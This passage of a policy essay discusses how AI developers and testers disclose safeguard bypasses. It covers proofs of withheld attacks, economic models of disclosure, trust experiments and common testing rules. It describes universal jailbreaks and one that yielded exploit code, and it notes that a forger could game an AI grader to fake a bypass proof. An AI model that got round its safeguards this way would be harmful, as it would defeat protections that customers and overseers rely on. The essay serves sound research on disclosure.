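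Google used such a proof in March 2026 to support its claim about an attack it withheld. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that future quantum computers could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously thought necessary. They discussed the disclosure with the US government and did not publish the quantum circuits, which are the sequences of operations that such a computer would run. Google instead published a proof that a secret circuit gave the right answer on 9,024 random inputs and stayed within stated size limits. By the same arithmetic as before, that many correct answers without an error make an error rate above about 0.03 percent unlikely. The tested circuit performs only one essential step of the attack.

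Within weeks, Trail of Bits, a security company, had forged a proof of a better result. The proof passed Google's checks while claiming that a circuit used none of the most resource-intensive operations, when it actually used nearly six million. The forgery exploited bugs in the program that simulated and measured the circuit, not flaws in the cryptography. Google fixed the bugs, which didn't affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. It also argues that a proof can't replace eventual disclosure, since defenders still need the technical details once a patch is out.

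The secret lasted about two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney, who found the improvement and helped publish the proof, recounts that a researcher in France worked out circuits of similar cost by reading the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney now thinks the team should have published the circuits. He argues that announcing a secret draws people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it, and that the announcement also lets a violent adversary know whom to threaten.

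His first two reasons apply to any statement that an attack exists, and a convincing proof probably makes them stronger, because attackers no longer have to wonder whether the claim is a bluff. But the case doesn't show how much difference the announcement made, because the key ideas had already been published and the Google team hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

### Why AI models are harder to cover

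An outside researcher can download OpenSSL to prove it has a flaw, but can't run a closed AI model inside a proof because the model's weights are secret. Only the developer could produce that proof, and the developer's claims are often the ones that need checking.

Another obstacle is that a chatbot's replies vary. Part of the variation is deliberate randomness, which a proof can handle by fixing the random numbers in advance. The rest comes from rounding. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that results can change with the order in which a computer adds numbers and with how many requests it handles together. One changed word then alters everything after it. His system avoids this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, the replacement's first choice for the next word or word fragment matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. A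 proof that the replacement gave a dangerous answer would thus leave some doubt about whether the original would have.

Time and expense are smaller obstacles than they were. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply (a token is a word or part of one) from a fairly small model would take about 18 days. Solberg's system proves about 4,000 tokens from a larger model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. His proofs gradually leak information about the weights, so they suit only models whose weights are public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs that keep the weights hidden, for use by commercial services.

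These systems were built to let a customer check that a company ran the promised model. That could help with safeguard testing, for example by confirming that customers are getting the version a tester examined. But the customer already knows the prompt, and Solberg's system includes it in the public statement, so a proof of a bypass would publish the attack. A proof for a withheld attack would have to hide the prompt and most of the answer, and cover any safety classifiers around the model.

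The proof would then need a definition of success. A program either reads forbidden memory or it doesn't, but no formula determines whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon. An AI grader could run inside the proof, but its mistakes would matter much more than in an ordinary test. FAR.AI's graders wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless answers, which hardly affects a comparison between models. But someone trying to forge a bypass could keep generating harmless answers until the grader flagged one, and then prove that result.

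A proof of this kind could at best show that a bypass exists. Proving that none exists, or that a fix stops every variation, would require covering every possible prompt.

For now, a sealed report and a live test can provide most of the same assurance. A researcher could write down the technique, publish its hash, and only then let a reviewer choose 50 harmful requests. The reviewer would watch the technique run on the developer's current model and publish how many requests it unblocked. Because the technique was fixed beforehand, the researcher couldn't tailor it to the requests. Nobody has to prove anything about the inside of the model, but the test has to take place before the developer blocks the bypass, and the public has to trust the reviewer.

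## What disclosure does to trust in developers

Most people who read about a bypass will decide whether to believe the developer without comparing hashes or rerunning a tester's attacks. A disclosure can change how much people rely on the model, whether they believe the developer, and whether anyone can hold the developer to what it said, but these don't always change together.

OpenAI disclosed that AISI had beaten GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. This gave customers good reason to rely less on the model's refusals, but slightly more reason to believe OpenAI, because it had published something embarrassing. Customers still couldn't hold OpenAI to much, because the company said only that it "has worked to" fix those bypasses. If OpenAI had promised to publish a retest by a certain date, customers could have complained if it missed the deadline.

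A developer shouldn't count lost trust in the model as a harm of disclosure if the model never deserved that trust. If a model's refusals don't work, a hospital that relies on them should rely on them less. The developer has more to gain from being believed the next time, especially if it then needs to say that a bypass is minor. Anthropic needed to say this in June 2026, and the government didn't believe it.

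### Why silence should count as bad news

Economic theory gives companies a strong reason to disclose bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that a seller who can't lie will end up revealing everything.

Milgrom imagines a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, either because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If the buyer can also tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

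Suppose five AI companies have each measured the percentage of attacks their safeguards stop, and the results are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores but not which company has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each company scored the average, 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the company with 50 now gains by publishing too. That leaves an average of 20, so the company with 30 also publishes. Customers can then work out that the last company scored 10, even though it published nothing.

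The argument depends on customers knowing that every company has a score. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers keep quiet even when disclosure wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. One of its explanations is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell a company that is withholding bad news from one that has no news.

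Now suppose there are ten companies. Five have the same scores as before, and the other five have never tested their safeguards, which are average. If the companies with 30 and 10 keep quiet, customers see seven silent companies and can't tell them apart. Their average score is

(5 × 50 + 30 + 10) / 7 ≈ 41

Both companies with bad results are better off not publishing and staying in this group. The company with 50 still publishes, because 50 is better than 41. The table shows what happens as testing becomes more common.

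| Share of companies that have tested | Scores that companies hide | Score that customers assume for a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| All | None successfully | 10 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 24 |
| 50 percent | 10 and 30 | 41 |

The leading AI developers describe their testing in system cards, so customers know that pre-launch results exist. Customers have a much harder time finding out what a developer has learned since launch. Until Barton-Cooper wrote about the universal bypass he had reported to SpaceXAI, the public had no way of knowing that the company had received a report.

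Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, assumes that investors have some chance of finding out whether a firm has received information. The higher that chance, the worse the news has to be before the firm will withhold it. AI testers could use this result by announcing a test before anyone publishes the outcome. For example, AISI could announce that it had tested a certain model's cyber safeguards in a certain week. Attackers would learn almost nothing, and customers would notice if the outcome never appeared.

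Unlike Milgrom's salesman, a developer can have a good reason to stay silent. Announcing an unfixed bypass can draw attackers to it, so a responsible developer and one protecting its reputation may both say nothing. That reason mostly disappears once the developer has blocked the bypass. Customers therefore have more reason to suspect a company that never mentions old, fixed bypasses than one that is quiet about current ones.

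Milgrom's other condition, that the seller can't lie, also holds only partly. California's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk partly serves as a truth-in-advertising law, but customers can't ask for a demonstration if they can't see the attack.

### People are not sceptical enough

Even when all the conditions hold, people don't reason as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it. The other, the receiver, then acted on either that information or the sender's silence.

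Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on how they had done. Senders' decisions to withhold were fairly well informed, because they predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more.

AI customers probably get worse feedback than the receivers in the game did. A bank that chose a model because it had heard of no problems may never learn what the developer knew at the time. However, large customers employ security staff whose job is to be suspicious, and these customers can ask questions during contract negotiations, which the receivers could not do. The finding probably applies best to the general public and small businesses.

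Regulators who want developers to disclose bypasses therefore can't rely on customers to punish silence.

### Admitting bad news first

Psychologists and lawyers use the phrase "stealing thunder" for admitting something damaging before someone else reveals it. In many experiments, this made people think better of the person who confessed.

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, studied what a confession should contain when the person can't or won't give more details of the offence. A developer that withholds a bypass technique has much the same problem. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about Brian, a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some students learned of the donation from an oversight committee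 and others from Brian himself. In some versions Brian explained why he was coming forward, and in others he described how his team had investigated and found the donation. He returned the money in every version. The students rated him from 1 to 9.

| Who revealed the donation | Trustworthiness | Credibility | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oversight committee | 3.76 | 4.34 | 4.66 |
| Brian, with no explanation | 4.75 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
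| Brian, explaining why he came forward | 5.63 | 5.75 | 6.24 |
| Brian, explaining how his team found it | 5.73 | 5.66 | 6.08 |
| Brian, explaining both | 5.58 | 5.69 | 6.08 |

A simple confession raised Brian's trustworthiness rating by about a point, and adding either explanation raised it by almost another point. Giving both explanations raised it no more than giving one.

The researchers then pooled this experiment with five others, some of them about a doctor whose patient had suffered complications, for a total of 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. Not every experiment had shown the benefits individually. In the pooled results, confessing still improved all three ratings, while explanations improved trustworthiness and credibility but no longer improved perceived expertise. The effects were small: the correlation between confessing and trustworthiness was 0.13, so confessing accounted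 for less than 2 percent of the variation in trustworthiness ratings. The paper reports the same correlation for the extra benefit of an explanation, but the test statistic is only about half as large, so the true effect is probably smaller.

AI developers can follow the practical advice without helping attackers. A developer could write, for example, that its own staff found the bypass during a routine check, and that it is telling customers because some of them rely on the model's refusals. The result on expertise is less encouraging, since customers care at least as much about whether a developer can build good safeguards as about whether it is honest. A well-explained disclosure may persuade them that the developer is honest without persuading them that it is competent.

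The design leaves out the option that tempts companies most, which is to keep quiet and get away with it. In every version of the story, Brian either confessed or got caught. A developer that finds a bypass in its own model has to weigh a sure loss of trust from confessing against a possible loss from exposure. Suppose exposure would lower trust in it by 3 points and confession would lower it by 2. Confessing then protects its reputation only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. The chance may well be that high for a universal bypass of a leading chatbot, because skilled testers keep finding such bypasses, but it is probably much lower for an obscure, narrow one.

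Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people give more credit to a confession when the offence would probably have stayed secret. A developer thus earns the most credit when it has the weakest reason to disclose a bypass, and less when AISI was about to publish the bypass anyway.

*Softening the blow* (2013), a study of companies, reports that admitting negative information considerably reduced the damage for some, but for companies with a good reputation it made no difference whether the news came from the company or from someone else. If AI follows the same pattern, developers that the public already distrusts have the most to gain from candour. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that admitting bad news first may not work equally well in every culture.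 This matters for developers with customers in many countries, such as Moonshot, but six pairs are too few to predict how people in any one country would react.

A student who reads about a fictional politician for a few minutes also has nothing at stake. A company that has built its product on a model can't easily switch, whatever it thinks of the developer's honesty, and a government may care only about what the bypass lets people do. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a developer is more believable if it admits a problem early and explains it than if it is exposed, but they can't be used to predict how many customers it would keep.

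### What investors do

Anthony Bettini, a researcher at the security firm McAfee, studied Microsoft's share price on Patch Tuesday, the regular day on which the company discloses flaws and releases patches. According to TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008), the price was routinely lower on those days, and Bettini largely blamed press coverage and the worries that came with it. But the dips were minor and short-lived compared with other movements in the market.

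This is mildly reassuring for a company that discloses flaws on a schedule and has patches ready. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of suddenly announcing a bypass that nobody can fix. For a company like Google, which has many businesses besides AI, a change in the share price would also be a crude measure of what people thought of one chatbot.

Bettini warned that a clever investor or researcher could manipulate the disclosure process. Confidential bypass reports carry a similar danger. If a serious report could lead a government to take a model offline, people who know about it during the embargo have information that investors would pay for. Organizations that collect these reports should restrict their staff's trading in the companies involved.

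### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies warn about their models to advertise them, since a model that could break into a bank must be very capable. After the Fable 5 suspension, The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* pointed out the irony for anyone who had accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. The company had spent months warning loudly about its Mythos models' hacking abilities and showing how superior they were. Now it had to argue that models already on the market could do similar things.

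Anthropic's two positions are compatible. Mythos could be far better than its rivals at hacking even if the bypass in Amazon's report produced only what those rivals could also do. But after months of hearing that the model was dangerous, the public suddenly heard that the bypass was minor, with no published severity rating to reconcile the two claims. Many people understandably thought the company was saying whatever suited it.

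Anthropic can also point to the drawbacks of its own caution. It restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, and users complained that Fable's safeguards were too strict. It kept customer data for 30 days to help it investigate bypasses, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic says this policy creates "real costs for us with customers". A company interested only in publicity could have issued the warnings without taking these measures. The warnings may also have backfired, because an official cited Mythos's abilities to justify treating Anthropic differently from other developers.

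Publicity may still have played a part, since a sincere warning can also be good advertising. That criticism is much stronger for warnings about a model's abilities, which flatter the developer, than for statements about bypasses, which admit that its safeguards failed. A statement about a bypass can also flatter the developer if most of it describes how impressive the forbidden answers were. A developer can avoid the suspicion by describing the bypass's effect in one undramatic sentence.

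Developers have a practical reason to keep their disclosures from looking like marketing. *Weathering the crisis*, a 2016 experiment, found that stealing thunder, or disclosing a problem before others do, worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. If customers come to see every admission as marketing, even sincere developers may lose the benefit of confessing first.

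### Do repeated warnings lose their force?

Another complaint about warnings is that people stop listening. This depends on whether a developer issues the same warning regardless of what it knows.

Suppose 10 percent of models have a serious unfixed bypass. If a developer attaches a warning to every model, a customer who reads one learns nothing, and the chance that this model has a serious bypass is still 10 percent. Now suppose the developer warns about 80 percent of the models that have such a bypass and mistakenly warns about 5 percent of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a warning is

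(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64 percent

If there is no warning, the chance falls to about 2 percent. The customer can now act on a warning and, to some extent, on the lack of one.

OpenAI's statement that some universal bypasses probably exist for any model like GPT-6 Astra is honest, but it will be just as true of the next model. Its account of AISI's results on GPT-5.6 instead describes a particular test whose result could have been different. Developers can publish many specific statements like that without tiring readers, provided that readers can quickly tell which ones apply to them.

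Officials reacted to Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 but apparently not to AISI's, which was described in the system card. They may never have read the card, so their lack of reaction isn't clear evidence of warning fatigue.

### Do developers play down bypasses?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make nearly the opposite accusation. They argue that developers, who grade the reports themselves, have an incentive to understate how severe bypasses are, because admitting to a universal bypass damages their reputation.

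Several episodes fit this account. For example, Anthropic delayed mentioning the Fable 5 exploit code, Moonshot appealed to its own refusal rate, and OpenAI put AISI's results deep in the GPT-5.6 system card.

Other episodes don't fit it. Anthropic acknowledged the universal bypass that someone found in its public test, and OpenAI volunteered that nobody outside the company had confirmed its final fix for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also described bypasses that its own automated searches had found, which it could have kept secret with little risk of being found out.

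Developers can also accurately call a bypass "minor" if it reaches only the safety margin that Anthropic says it builds into its classifiers. In that case, outsiders who count every bypass as a disaster overstate the problem. But the developer decides where the margin ends, so this defense will satisfy few critics until someone else can check that boundary.

The public record shows that developers sometimes understate bypasses and sometimes volunteer bad news. We can't tell from it how often they understate them, because a bypass that a company keeps secret leaves no public trace.

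Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose appeals to an independent expert, which could discourage developers from understatement. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and each override would be counted in published totals. A company that regularly overruled experts would have to explain why. The totals would also help outsiders hold the developer accountable, even if they never saw a bypass.

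A company can exaggerate what its model can do and also play down how its safeguards fail, so the marketing and understatement criticisms can both be true of it. Readers should therefore give the most weight to statements that make neither the model nor the safeguards look good. Anthropic made such a statement when it admitted that Amazon's technique had produced exploit code, which weaker models could also write.

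### The cost of disclosing alone

A developer that discloses its bypasses while its rivals stay silent may look worse than they do, even if its model is safer. Suppose Developer A's model has 10 serious bypasses, and A searches hard and finds 8. Developer B's model has 40, but B hardly looks and finds 4. The table shows how many bypasses a customer would hear about under different rules.

| Rule | Developer A (10 bypasses) | Developer B (40 bypasses) |
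|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, and only A discloses | 8 | 0 |
| Both must publish every bypass they know of | 8 | 4 |
| The same outsiders test both models equally and find a fifth of the bypasses | 2 | 8 |

Consider two developers, A and B, where A searches harder for bypasses in its own model and discloses what it finds. If disclosure is voluntary, A looks less safe than B both because it finds more bypasses and because it reports them. A law requiring both to publish what they know would only partly fix this, since A would still report more bypasses and B could improve its figures by no longer searching. Customers can reliably tell which model is safer only when both models face the same test.

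A customer who judged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI by how many failures they had admitted could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for bypasses and have described their own failures in some detail, while Google and SpaceXAI exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes. Yet when FAR.AI attacked a leading model from each company, it found universal bypasses only in Google's and SpaceXAI's.

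Outside grades don't yet correct for this very well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has graded developers' safety practices since 2024, looked at disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 index. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The category covers more than bypasses, so the equal grades may be fair overall. But OpenAI and Anthropic get no credit for accepting bypass reports, so the grades give Google no particular reason to start accepting them.

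Common reporting rules would have to cover testing as well as disclosure. One workable version would have the same outside testers spend the same number of hours on each leading model, with the same access, and publish all the results on the same day. Each developer would then report how long it took to fix what the testers found. Repair time is probably a fairer measure than the number of bypasses reported, because a popular model will attract more reports than an obscure one with equally good safeguards. The testers should try variants of each bypass before counting it as fixed, so that a developer can't improve its average with a hasty block.

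Such rules would also restore the economic argument for disclosure. Customers would know that every company had a result, so a company with a bad one couldn't withhold it and pass for one that hadn't tested. Regular publication days might also reduce the shock of each announcement, as they seem to have done for Microsoft, but the share-price study included no comparison with unscheduled disclosures to confirm this.

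The Frontier Model Forum's members could agree to have their safeguards tested on the same terms, but a voluntary agreement wouldn't bind companies outside the forum, and a member with poor results could leave. A legal requirement would reach more companies. Anthropic has argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so the company would find it hard to object to such testing.

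Until such rules exist, a developer that discloses alone can limit the loss of trust by reporting how much testing it did. "We found eight bypasses" sounds alarming by itself. The developer can add, just as honestly, that it found them in 2,000 hours of expert testing and that its competitors haven't published a comparable figure, which gives customers a question to ask those competitors.
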